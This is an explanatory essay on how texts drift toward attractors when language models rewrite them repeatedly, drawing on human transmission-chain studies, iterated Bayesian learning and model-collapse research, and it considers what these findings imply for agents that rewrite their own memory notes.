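# Attractors in repeated language-model rewriting, and what they predict for agent memory

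## Background: the telephone game as a repeated process

In a transmission chain, each member receives a text from the previous member, produces a version of it, and passes on only that version. Children know this as the telephone game. Psychologists have run such chains with people for about a century, and in the past few years researchers have run them with large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage continues. Researchers give the model a story with an instruction such as "rephrase this text", feed its output back in with the same instruction, and repeat this for ten or fifty steps.

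Texts often drift in a consistent direction when language models rewrite them repeatedly. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of fifty steps and saw the toxicity of the texts fall quickly to almost nothing. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them. When chains from many different starting texts approach the same state, researchers call that state an attractor, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems.

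AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, often keep notes and rewrite them between sessions. An agent that summarises its own summaries is playing something like a telephone game with itself. How far the findings about chains apply to such an agent depends on exactly what repeats and how we define "settling".

### Bartlett's chains of people

The classic human version is the method of serial reproduction in *Remembering* (1932), by the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett. One participant read a story and wrote it out from memory, the next participant did the same with that written version, and so on. Before Bartlett, the Victorian archaeologist Augustus Pitt-Rivers had passed drawings along a line of friends, each of whom copied the previous copy without seeing the original, as *Evolution in the repeated copying of designs* recounts.

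Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, traces Bartlett's experiments to a 1917 dissertation on "conventionalization", the process by which a group reshapes foreign cultural material toward patterns it already knows. This, rather than memory, was Bartlett's first concern. He used folk tales from distant societies, most famously the Native American story *The War of the Ghosts*, because unfamiliar material makes the reshaping visible. He also held that the finished form varies from group to group, so the same material can end up very different. Likewise, the endpoint of a chain of language models depends on which models are in it, and there is no reason to expect all models to reach the same one.

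In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall argue that Bartlett's evidence does not show that memory always distorts, although textbooks usually credit him with showing this. Trivial or disconnected details sometimes persisted surprisingly well, and one woman could still recall two proper names from *The War of the Ghosts* about ten years after reading it. On their reading, material that fits what a person already knows should persist with little change, while material that fits badly but can still be absorbed gets transformed. Either way, Bartlett wrote, "the final product approaches stability".

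He also thought that experimental conditions strongly favoured abbreviation, and that participants took more care than people do in daily life, which would make the laboratory changes too small. These biases push in different directions, and language-model chains have their own equivalents. If a story shrinks in one of these chains, the wording of the instruction may be as much the cause as the model.

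The same book describes a second method, repeated reproduction, in which one person reproduced the same material several times at growing intervals. This is closer to an agent revising its own notes, but Bartlett's participants worked from memory, whereas the agent can read its last set of notes.

### What "attractor" means

The anthropologist Dan Sperber generalized Bartlett's observation. His cultural attraction theory starts from the claim that people reconstruct ideas using what they already know and care about, rather than copying them with occasional errors. If many people reconstruct ideas in similar ways, a population's ideas will move in a predictable direction. The theory suits language models well, because a model asked to rephrase a text composes a new one each time, and its changes are no more random than a person's.

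Sperber insisted that an attractor is a statistical construct. The term describes a pattern in the transformations without explaining its cause. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, found that researchers use the word for four different things: the tendency of individuals to transform ideas in patterned ways, a point around which ideas cluster, any variant whose share of the population is growing, and an equilibrium at which the population settles.

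Buskell separates these meanings with a model of smoking that Nicolas Claidière and Sperber published in 2007. Each person smokes between zero and thirty cigarettes a day. In every generation, newcomers pick an older smoker to learn from, then adjust what they learn toward five or twenty-five. If newcomers pick at random, most people end up near those two values. But if newcomers have a strong enough preference for learning from people who smoke ten, the population clusters around ten, even though each person still adjusts what they learn in the same way. We therefore can't infer the pull on individuals from where the population ends up alone.

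Language-model chains can also combine selection with rewriting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models generate ten candidate paraphrases at each step and passed on the most probable one. The endpoints therefore reflect both this selection rule and the models' paraphrasing habits. A person who keeps only the summaries they like would add a different selection effect.

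An attractor can also have causes outside people's minds. Buskell's list includes motives (the Qing dynasty made the Manchu braid mandatory on pain of death) and surroundings (nobody makes pots where there is no clay). Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, likewise stress that people often overlook non-cognitive factors. In a language-model chain, the obvious outside factor is the instruction. Perez and colleagues found that "continue this text" pulled texts toward an attractor most strongly, followed by "take inspiration from this text" and then "rephrase". It is therefore safest to treat an attractor as belonging to the combination of a model and an instruction.

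The most convenient definition of an attractor in such chains is a state, or a small set of states, that the process approaches from many different starting points. Perez and colleagues treat attraction as a matter of degree and use a regression line to estimate an attractor's position and its strength, which lies between 0 and 1.

### One step, and what many steps can lead to

One step of a chain looks like this:

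text(t+1) ~ Model(instruction, text(t))

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from". Models usually choose each next word with some randomness, so the same text and instruction can give different results on different runs. The next text depends on text(t) but not on any earlier text, which makes the process a Markov chain. A detail that one rewriting drops is therefore lost unless a later one happens to add it back.

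A fixed point is a state that a step leaves unchanged. For example, if the instruction is to correct spelling mistakes, a correctly spelled sentence should come back unchanged.

A limit cycle is a set of states that the process visits in rotation. In an example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster, and by the seventh round it was alternating between a version with "safeguard" and "prevent" and a version with "protection" and "stop". The seventh and ninth versions still differed by one word. Cycles in real text tend to be approximate, so researchers look for high similarity between texts two rounds apart instead of exact repetition.

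An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. If repeated rewriting turns both angry and timid letters of complaint into much the same courteous letter, but turns poems into something else, then the letters are in the same basin and the poems are outside it.

When rewriting is random, a chain may never stop at one text. The long-run probability that it visits each possible state can still settle, and together these probabilities are called the stationary distribution. For example, a model that writes a new story inspired by the last one might keep producing new stories forever, while the share set in a lighthouse stays at 30%.

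A toy example makes this concrete. Let every story be either cheerful or grave. Suppose a cheerful story has a 90% chance of leading to another cheerful one, and a grave story has a 30% chance of leading to a cheerful one. Write p for the long-run share of cheerful stories. For p to stay constant, the flow out of the cheerful state must equal the flow into it:

0.1 × p = 0.3 × (1 − p)

This gives p = 0.75. Any single chain keeps switching between the two tones, but at a late step it has a three in four chance of being cheerful.

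### Watching a property instead of a text

Researchers track a measured property of each text because nobody can map the probabilities of all possible texts. The property may be length, a sentiment score, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Perez and colleagues ran chains from 20 human-written texts, using six models and three instructions, with five chains for each combination. They tracked four properties: toxicity, as a classifier's estimate from 0 to 1; positivity, on a scale from −1 to 1; length, in characters; and difficulty, using the Gunning-Fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs.

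In the same chains, toxicity collapsed into a narrow peak at zero, while positivity under the "rephrase" instruction kept much of its original spread. Anyone claiming that a chain has converged therefore needs to name the property. Toxicity is also an easy case, because zero is the bottom of its scale and texts as different as a recipe and a legal contract can both score zero.

The formula for a step applies to whole texts, but it may not apply to a single property of them, such as length. Two texts of 800 characters, one a list of figures and the other a rambling anecdote, will probably have quite different lengths after the next summary. A property's current value can therefore be a poor predictor of its next value, even when the full text would be a good one.

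The long-run result also can't be judged from the first step. With the "take inspiration" instruction, Perez and colleagues found that Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, reached a related conclusion about people. They had 512 participants learn how often particular words went with objects, or particular marbles with containers, and measured how much variety the participants removed when they reproduced what they had seen. They then used these single-step results to predict what several generations of learners would do. The individual biases gave information about the long-run result but did not correspond to it one to one.

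### Forgetting and concentration

A chain forgets its starting text when the probability of each endpoint is the same whichever text began the chain. Endpoints are concentrated when they lie close together. People often conflate the two as "convergence", but neither implies the other.

The cheerful and grave stories show forgetting without concentration. After one step, a chain that began cheerful has a 90% chance of being cheerful and a chain that began grave has a 30% chance, a gap of 60 percentage points. Each further step multiplies the gap by 0.6, so after ten steps it is about 0.6 of a percentage point, and the starting tone has almost no effect on the current one. But about a quarter of the chains are grave at that point, and that proportion stays the same however long the chains run.

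Chains can also end at nearly the same point and still preserve information about their starting texts. If every chain from one text ends with a sentiment score of 0.10 and every chain from another ends at 0.12, an observer can tell from the score which text a chain began with. A strict limit cycle can preserve this information too. If two wordings alternate, for example, the one that appears at step fifteen may depend on the starting text.

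In the chains that Perez and colleagues ran with two Llama3 models, the final texts formed two clusters by positivity. The chains may have switched between clusters at random, so that where they ended no longer depended on where they began. Or there may have been two basins, with the starting text determining which cluster a chain joined. A histogram of all the endpoints looks the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires running several chains from each starting text and checking whether chains with the same origin end up in the same cluster.

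### Four processes that look alike

Much confusion comes from carrying a result over from one kind of repetition to another. Four kinds matter here.

| Process | What the next step receives | What changes | Can the starting text still have an influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission chain | The last text and an instruction | The text | Only through what the last text still carries |
| Conversation with full history | The whole transcript | The transcript, which grows | Yes, directly, while it remains in the transcript |
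| Retraining on model output | Text from the previous model, as training data | The model's weights | Through the training data, especially if it includes original text |
| Memory rewriting | The last notes and new experience | The notes | Through the notes, or directly if the agent keeps a raw log |

In a conversation, the model can see its earlier phrases and repeat them. Wang and colleagues distinguish their cycles from such repetition because no step in their chains had access to the earlier rounds. A transcript that keeps growing cannot have a fixed point, so only properties of the latest message, such as its topic or tone, can settle.

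Perez and colleagues contrast their transmission chains, in which the model is the same at every step, with earlier work by Ilia Shumailov and others, in which each new model trained on the previous model's output. Retraining changes the weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds, so the repeated step changes as the process goes on. Those sequences of models sometimes collapsed toward the most likely outputs, and the rare ones disappeared.

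An agent that rewrites its memory adds an input that the plain chain lacks:

memory(t+1) ~ Model(instruction, memory(t), experience(t))

If the new experience keeps roughly the same character, the notes may approach a stable pattern that depends on both the experience and the model. If the agent's work keeps changing, the notes may never settle. Studies of human chains face a milder version of this problem. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024) notes that critics call linear chains unrealistic because people outside the laboratory usually learn from several others. The review defends the simple design as a way to isolate causes, but also describes an experiment in which people who learned once from each of two demonstrators transmitted better than people who learned twice from the same one. A raw log, the unaltered record of what an agent saw and did, could similarly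 give the agent a second source if it rereads the log before rewriting its notes.

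## Measuring where a chain settles and how strongly it is pulled

Perez and colleagues estimated an attractor's position and strength for every combination of model, instruction and text property they tried. This took 1,800 chains and 90,000 generated texts. The strength measures forgetting, although readers can easily mistake it for concentration.

### The chains

The six models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B from Meta, and Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B from Mistral AI. All six came out between December 2023 and July 2024. Newer models were already available when Perez and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and the six are now several generations old.

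The "rephrase" instruction included the words "without modifying its meaning", and all three instructions told the model to output only its new text. This matters most for "continue", because the next model receives the continuation without the passage before it, so nothing of the starting text remains after one step except what the continuation carries over.

One starting text was a furious letter to a former friend about a quarrel over combat service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it fifty times, the letter was much shorter and calmer, but it still ended the friendship over an accusation of lying and some remarks about Vietnam. The "take inspiration" chain ended with a short sermon on authentic relationships, and the "continue" chain ended with a farewell to a dead friend.

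To get a wide range of starting values, the researchers picked five scientific abstracts that differed in difficulty, five social media comments that differed in toxicity, and ten news articles that differed in positivity or length. The drawback is that this ties the properties to genres. The hardest texts are probably abstracts and the most toxic are probably comments, so an abstract may stay difficult through a chain just because it still reads like an abstract.

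Before estimating any attractors, Perez and colleagues checked whether the steps after the first one change anything. For each model and instruction, they compared the values for the 100 texts at each later step with those at step one. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two samples in the share of texts below any given value. In most cases the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed, fell toward zero as the chains went on. This happened more often with the two looser instructions than with "rephrase".

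The researchers did not correct for running many tests because they based their conclusion on the trend, not on any single result. A bigger worry is that the test assumes independent samples, but five chains share each starting text, and the same chains supply both samples being compared. The test also can't show whether chains stop depending on their starting texts, because the distribution can shift while every text keeps its rank, or stay the same while texts change rank.

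### From a straight line to a position and a strength

To estimate an attractor, plot each chain as a point, with the property's starting value on the horizontal axis and its value after fifty steps on the vertical axis. Then fit a straight line:

final = I + s × initial

I is the intercept. The slope s is the share of the initial difference between two texts that remains at the end. If s is 1, a text that starts five points above another also ends five points above it on average. If s is 0, the line predicts the same final value for every text.

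Perez and colleagues then assume that another fifty steps would do to the final text what the first fifty did to the starting text. The attractor's position is the value that such a block of steps leaves unchanged. It satisfies x = I + s × x, which gives

position = I / (1 − s)

Each block multiplies the distance from this position by s, so after k blocks

value = position + s^k × (initial − position)

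The chain settles whenever s is between −1 and 1. The strength of the pull is 1 − s, the share of the distance to the settling point that one block removes.

As an invented example, suppose I = 2, s = 0.2, and the starting text scores 10. After fifty steps it scores 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4, and after a hundred steps it scores 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8. The limit is 2 / (1 − 0.2) = 2.5, and the strength is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

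If every step is the same linear map, the fifty equal slopes must multiply to 0.2, so each is about 0.97. The first rewrite then takes the text from 10 to about 9.8, which a reader would probably miss. After fifty steps, the text has covered four fifths of its initial distance to the attractor.

| Steps | Slope | Strength | Score of a text that started at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 9.8 |
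| 10 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 7.9 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 2.8 |

The strength therefore depends on the length of the chain, but the position does not. Comparing strengths from ten-step and fifty-step chains requires a conversion.

Estimates of position become unreliable when the pull is weak. A fitted line always passes through the average starting value and the average final value, so the position equals the average starting value plus the average change divided by the strength. If texts start at 10 on average and end at 11, a slope of 0.9 puts the attractor at 20, but a slope of 0.95 puts it at 30. With only twenty starting texts, a slope error of that size is quite possible.

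### What changes the pull

The fitted lines implied convergence for every combination of language model, instruction and property. To estimate how each of these three factors affects the strength of the pull, Perez and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that predicts strength as the sum of their separate effects. The ranges below are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true difference with 95% probability if the Bayesian model is right.

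"Take inspiration" gave a strength between 0.04 and 0.24 higher than "rephrase", and "continue" between 0.22 and 0.42 higher. These instructions differ in more than the freedom they allow, so the researchers also asked Llama3-8B for a new text with "very minor", "a few small", "moderate", "notable" or "radical" changes. More freedom gave stronger attractors for every property except length, perhaps because the words describing the changes mainly concern meaning and leave length open at every level. Rewording each of the three main instructions in five ways made little difference.

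A paraphrasing chain can be very stable and still have a low strength in Perez and colleagues' sense. If it stops moving close to where it began, its endpoint depends heavily on the starting text. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore need not conflict with their findings, though it seems to. In its experiments with a single model, repeated paraphrasing made successive texts more and more alike, while repeated negation kept the texts changing with no stable pattern.

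Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the properties measured. Its strength was roughly 0.13 to 0.36 higher than that of positivity and difficulty, and 0.24 to 0.47 higher than that of length. Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini showed weaker attraction than GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. This may mean that more capable models preserve texts better, but six models are too few to establish it.

The position for positivity also varied. "Take inspiration" and "continue" both led to more positive texts than "rephrase", by between 0.1 and 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1, and Llama3-8B settled at a less positive value than four of the other five models. The analysis found no such differences for difficulty or length, but this is weak evidence that none exist. The credible intervals there are about 5.5 units wide, as wide as the standard normal priors of the strength analysis would make them for a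 difference without any data. If the position analysis used the same priors, the data hardly affected those results.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. With Llama3-8B, raising it strengthened attraction in the "rephrase" and "take inspiration" tasks, but not in "continue". Perez and colleagues suggest that randomness loosens a task's constraints, and "continue" has few of them.

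They also compared Base and Instruct versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B. A Base model has learned only to continue text, while its Instruct version has been fine-tuned, or trained further, to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The Instruct versions settled on shorter and more difficult texts than the Base versions. Their attraction was stronger for toxicity and weaker for difficulty, while the attractor positions for toxicity and positivity were nearly the same. The researchers guess that fine-tuning strengthens attraction where people agree about what they want, as with toxicity, and weakens attraction inherited from the training data where people disagree. Two pairs of models are too few to confirm this, but the Base models also showed attraction, so it does not require fine-tuning.

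In a smaller experiment, chains alternated between Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The attractor often, but not always, lay between the positions the two models reached separately.

### Predicting step fifty from step ten

To check the method, Perez and colleagues estimated positions and strengths from the first ten steps of each chain and compared the predictions with the texts at step fifty. The distributions had moved toward the predicted positions and appeared narrower where the predicted strength was higher. This is encouraging, but the researchers judged the match by eye and used the same chains for both the prediction and the outcome. A stricter test would compare the ten-step slope, raised to the fifth power, with the fifty-step slope for new starting texts. In the invented example, 0.72 to the fifth power is about 0.2, as expected.

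That test is likely to fail in some cases. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, describes a fifty-step chain in which the story stayed the same for stretches and changed in bursts between them. In the main study, a "continue" chain of Mistral-7B went from 12 hashtags at one step to 283 at the next, and later texts were almost entirely hashtags. Perez and colleagues removed such hashtags before the main analysis. A constant slope of 0.97 per step can describe the average of many chains like these, but it describes any single chain poorly.

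Even with a constant slope, the ranking of two models can reverse as rewriting continues. In an invented example, a text starts with a toxicity score of 1. At each step, model A halves the score's distance from 0.2, and model B reduces its distance from 0 by a fifth. After one step, A's text scores 0.6 and B's scores 0.8, so A looks safer. After nine steps, A's text has levelled off at about 0.2, while B's has fallen to 0.13.

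The reversal in toxicity between Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B follows this pattern. It comes from a single starting text with five chains per model, so it shows that a one-step test can mislead, but not how often.

### What the slope leaves out

A slope near zero means that the starting value no longer helps predict the final value, at least linearly. It doesn't measure how close together the final values are. Economists ran into this problem when they tested whether poor countries were catching up with rich ones. They regressed growth on initial income and took a negative coefficient as evidence of convergence. *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis* (Quah, 1993) showed that a coefficient of any sign is compatible with an unchanging spread of incomes. The fallacy is named after Francis Galton, who found that very tall parents have children who are less tall on average, although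 heights across the population do not bunch together.

The same can happen in a chain. Suppose the starting scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the slope is 0.2. The starting texts then contribute a standard deviation of only 1 to the final scores. If randomness during rewriting contributes a standard deviation of 4.9, the final scores are as spread out as the starting scores, even though the strength is 0.8. A higher temperature could therefore increase the measured strength while also spreading the final scores more widely.

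Measuring both forgetting and concentration requires several chains from each starting text. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and ran 100 chains from each with Gemini 3.0 Flash. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the average scores of the ten versions spanned 4.81 points at the start and 0.60 after a hundred steps. Because these are averages over many chains, the drop shows forgetting. The forgetting was not quite complete, since the more tentative and more assertive halves still differed by a statistically significant 0.25 points at the end. The evidence for concentration is less direct. The paper reports that 0.25-point difference as 0.45 standard deviations, which implies that individual endpoints had a standard deviation of roughly 0.56 points and so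 lay close together.

Errors in scoring the starting texts can also make an attractor appear where none exists. The positivity scorer adds up ratings of individual words, so it may misjudge a sarcastic comment and then misjudge the rewritten version differently. If chains leave true positivity unchanged, but scoring error accounts for a fifth of the variance in the starting scores and does not carry over to the final texts, the fitted slope is 0.8 instead of 1. The formulas then give an attractor of strength 0.2 near the average starting score. Comparing slopes after different numbers of steps can reveal the problem, because scoring error lowers the slope only at the first step, while a real pull keeps lowering it with each rewrite. A slope that is 0.8 after one step and still 0.8 after fifty suggests error.

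A straight-line fit gives only one position, so it cannot describe the two clusters of positivity scores that appeared only with the Llama3 models. Suppose that starting scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and that every negative text ends at −0.5 and every positive text at 0.5. No chain ends near neutral, and another fifty steps would not bring any of them closer. Yet the fitted slope is 0.75 and the position is 0, which looks like a weak pull toward neutral text. If each chain instead ends at −0.5 or 0.5 at random, with equal probability, the position is still 0 and the strength is a perfect 1. *Empirics for Economic Growth and Convergence* makes a similar point that regressions of this kind can mislead when countries are splitting into a rich group and a poor one.

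Chains that start from the same point can end in different places by chance alone. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) ran pairs of thirty-step GPT-4o-mini chains from the same prompt, and the two runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Those runs added each output to a growing transcript, so the figure does not directly apply to transmission chains.

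### Newer models

Researchers have since found settling in newer models and other kinds of text, but they measured it differently, so the strengths estimated for the 2024 models may not hold for current ones. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate twenty controversial topics and found that copies of the same model settled into behaviour characteristic of that model.

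Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, worked with small computer programs, where researchers can check exactly whether a chain has returned to an earlier state. In their main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite altered a program 300 times in a row, and the researchers accepted every valid change. They tried fifty wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87% of chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure the chain had already visited. The wording and the choice of model affected how fast this happened. To test whether the chains repeated structures only because a small programming language allows few of them, they also ran chains in which a conventional algorithm replaced random parts of the program. Those chains did not converge to a comparable degree.

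## Why repeated rewriting converges

The best-developed explanation treats each rewrite as learning, in which the writer forms a view of what the text says and then produces a new text from that view. Linguists built a model of this kind, called iterated learning, to study how languages change when children learn them from speakers who were once learners themselves. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out what happens in such a chain if every learner follows Bayes' rule. If learners choose among their hypotheses in one particular way, the starting point eventually has no effect, and the result depends only on what the learners were inclined to believe before they heard anything.

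### Learners who sample from their beliefs

Each learner sees some data d, such as a set of utterances, and considers hypotheses h about the language that produced them. Before seeing the data, it gives each hypothesis a probability P(h), its prior. Afterwards it holds a posterior probability:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d | h) is the probability of the data if h is true, and P(d) is the average of that probability over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The learner then samples a hypothesis from the posterior, generates new data from it, and passes the data on.

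To see where this leads, suppose that at some point in the chain the learners' hypotheses already follow the prior. The data they produce then follow P(d), and the next learner picks h with probability

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h)

where the sums run over all possible data. The last step works because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to 1. The prior therefore reproduces itself, which makes it a stationary distribution. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't rotate through them in a fixed order, the chain approaches this distribution from any start. Intuitively, the first learner's data are a single piece of information that every later step dilutes, while the prior acts again at each step.

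Griffiths and Kalish prefer to read a learner's "prior" as the amount of evidence the learner would need before adopting a hypothesis, rather than as a belief held in advance. It reflects memory limits, experience in other areas and the general tendencies of the learning algorithm. On this reading, a language model's prior would include the effects of its training data, its fine-tuning and probably the instruction. A definition this broad is hard to refute by itself, so the theory is easier to test through its claim about the long-run distribution.

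Experiments with people support that claim. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had chains of participants learn the relation between two quantities from the previous person's answers, and the chains converged to the relations people find easiest to learn. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) describe a case in which the first person saw twenty points scattered around a falling line and redrew them from memory. After nine such steps, the points lay along a rising line. They add that the experiment fails if one person plays every role, since that person remembers the earlier rounds.

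### A worked example

Let p be the share of cheerful sentences that a writer aims for. Suppose its prior is the distribution Beta(8,2), which means that it behaves as if it had already read eight cheerful sentences and two grave ones. It now reads ten sentences, of which k are cheerful. Its posterior is Beta(8 + k, 12 − k), with mean (8 + k)/20. On average k is 10p, so the expected next value of p is

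(8 + 10p) / 20

A chain that starts at 0.1 moves on average to 0.45, then 0.625, then 0.7125, and approaches 0.8. The average value after each step is a linear function of the value before it, with intercept 0.4 and slope 0.5. Perez and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to their chains, but over fifty steps instead of one.

With a prior Beta(a,b) and n observations per step, the slope is n/(n + a + b) and the fixed point is a/(a + b). Passing on more data slows convergence but doesn't change the fixed point. If each writer read ninety sentences instead of ten, the slope would be 0.9, and the chain would have reached only about 0.29 after three steps.

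In the long run, the chains' values follow Beta(8,2), so they remain spread around 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.12. A prior of Beta(0.8,0.2) has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 0.28 and most of its probability lies near 0 and 1. With this weaker prior, the influence of the starting point fades more slowly, though still completely, and the chains end up more scattered.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of a difference each rewrite preserves in real chains. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, the gap between tentative and assertive passages shrank by about seven eighths in a hundred steps. If it shrank by the same proportion at each step, every rewrite kept about 98% of it. In the example's terms, each rewrite would weight the text nearly fifty times as heavily as the prior, but repeated rewriting would still move the passages toward the prior.

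Chazelle and Wang proved that the starting language can survive indefinitely, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, if there are finitely many possible languages and the amount of data per learner grows with the logarithm of the learner's place in the chain. This slow growth is enough to keep the total risk small because the chance of mistaking one language for another falls exponentially with the number of examples. The number of examples per learner rises no more between the thousandth learner and the millionth than between the first and the thousandth. In a chain of ever-shorter summaries, the amount of data shrinks at each step instead.

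### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

The result changes if learners choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling. Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, each of which applies a single word to only some objects. A learner sees one object, hears whether the speaker applies the word to it, and decides which of the two languages the speaker is using.

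Suppose the two languages agree on half of the objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and the prior gives the first language a probability of 60%. Learners who sample end up speaking the first language 60% of the time, while learners who maximize speak it about 95% of the time, because they choose it whenever the evidence doesn't favour either language. The result for maximizers is the same for any prior between 50% and 95%. If the languages agreed on only a tenth of the objects, maximizers would speak the first language 76% of the time.

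The strength of a preference is therefore hard to infer from the endpoint it produces. The claim that repetition amplifies a bias also means different things for different chains. In a sampling chain, repetition can reveal a bias that is mostly hidden after one step, but the bias grows no stronger than it is in the prior. In a maximizing chain, repetition can make a slightly preferred output dominate almost completely.

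Something similar can happen when learners are not ideal Bayesians. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) reviews simulations in which small neural networks taught one another over 300 generations of ten networks each. The networks learned monotone quantifiers slightly more easily. "Most" is monotone because "most cats are asleep" stays true when another cat falls asleep, while "an even number of" is not. From random starting points, the chains produced languages with monotone quantifiers.

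### Do language models behave like Bayesian learners?

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used the theory to measure GPT-4's priors. For lifespans, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked what age he would reach. A program then drew a new current age at random between 1 and GPT-4's answer, and asked again. The model's weights never changed. They ran 100 chains of twelve rounds for each of several quantities, and estimated that the answers settled after two rounds for lifespans and eleven for the earnings of films.

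A prior recovered this way helped a little in predicting new judgments by GPT-4 about how strongly a protein affects a gene. When the protein activated the gene, the predictions correlated with the judgments at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. When the protein suppressed the gene, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the typical error was slightly worse with the recovered prior.

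These chains also test only half of a rewriting step, because GPT-4 made the inference but a program produced the next data by a known rule. In a rewriting chain the model does both, and the bias may enter when it writes. For example, a model could understand that a letter is furious and still rewrite it as a calm one. In a study of people, Ferdinand and colleagues found that mental load and the use of words affected both how participants encoded frequencies and what they produced, but only the changes in production removed variety.

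The most serious challenge comes from a coin-flip task in which GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. Its prediction then set the odds for the next ten flips. Over twelve rounds, the predictions moved toward nearly all heads or nearly none. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this pattern as GPT-4's prior and noted that chains of people produce a similar one.

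*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that a model with no prior would produce the same pattern. Suppose the model uses the proportion of heads it saw as the chance of heads in the next ten flips. After seven heads out of ten, that chance is 70%, and the next set might have six heads or eight. Eventually a set comes up all heads or all tails, and the chain can never leave that state. The average over many chains stays at the starting proportion, so a chain that starts with seven heads has a 70% chance of ending at all heads. In the formula above, a + b is zero and the slope is 1, so the starting value keeps its full influence on which of the two endpoints the chain reaches.

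Cui and Yu therefore varied the number of heads at the start and compared the endpoints. GPT-4o-mini matched the account without a prior, since its chance of ending at all heads rose in line with the starting number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same distribution from every start, and for the two Claude models it centred on a fair coin. GPT-4o almost always ended at all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only at all heads. Its endpoint therefore does not show that it expects coins to land heads every time.

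With lifespans, all six models' answers stopped depending on the starting age. So the same model can behave like a Bayesian sampler on one question and not on another, and you can't tell which from a chain's endpoint alone. The models date from 2024 and answered with single numbers, which differs greatly from a current model rewriting a page of prose.

### Retraining chains and model collapse

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) credits Yi Ren and colleagues with extending the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). According to Guo and colleagues, Ren's group proved that if models learn from their prompts in a roughly Bayesian way, repeated self-training strengthens their prior biases with every generation. The main uncertainty is whether models learn this way, and GPT-4o-mini's coin flips are a case where they don't.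 *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) concludes that what looks like drift is, in practice, text adapting to the preferences of models instead of people.

Guo and colleagues studied model collapse, the loss of variety and quality that occurs when developers train models on the output of earlier models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 50,000 passages, had the tuned model write 50,000 new ones, and repeated this for ten generations. Each generation started from the original base model, so every model had the same prior and only the data passed from one generation to the next. This process still involves retraining, but Zhu and Griffiths argue that their own method avoids collapse because it involves no training.

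One measure tracked how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structure. When Llama-2 started from ordinary text, the measure rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When it started from an artificially regular set of texts, the measure went from 0.52 to 0.54 and then to 0.33. The gap between the two runs shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, which is evidence of forgetting, meaning that the influence of the starting text fades, though it comes from only two starting points. Five repeat runs from ordinary text ended between 0.29 and 0.33. The paper cites this narrow range as evidence of an attractor, but runs that share a starting point can only show concentration, meaning that they end close together.

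The measure rose before it fell, which doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the theory, in which a bias grows steadily stronger. Guo and colleagues suggest that retraining first makes language more systematic and later strips out too much of it. They also found that selection can change the outcome. When they kept only the 70% of passages that a larger model scored best on tasks such as answering questions from the text, the measure ended at 0.48. Keeping a random 70% made no significant difference.

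The estimated change per generation shrinks exponentially, at a rate of about 0.18 without filtering and 0.09 with the quality filter. At a rate of 0.18, each generation's change is about 84% of the previous one, so 95% of the total change has happened by generation 17. At 0.09, that takes about 33 generations.

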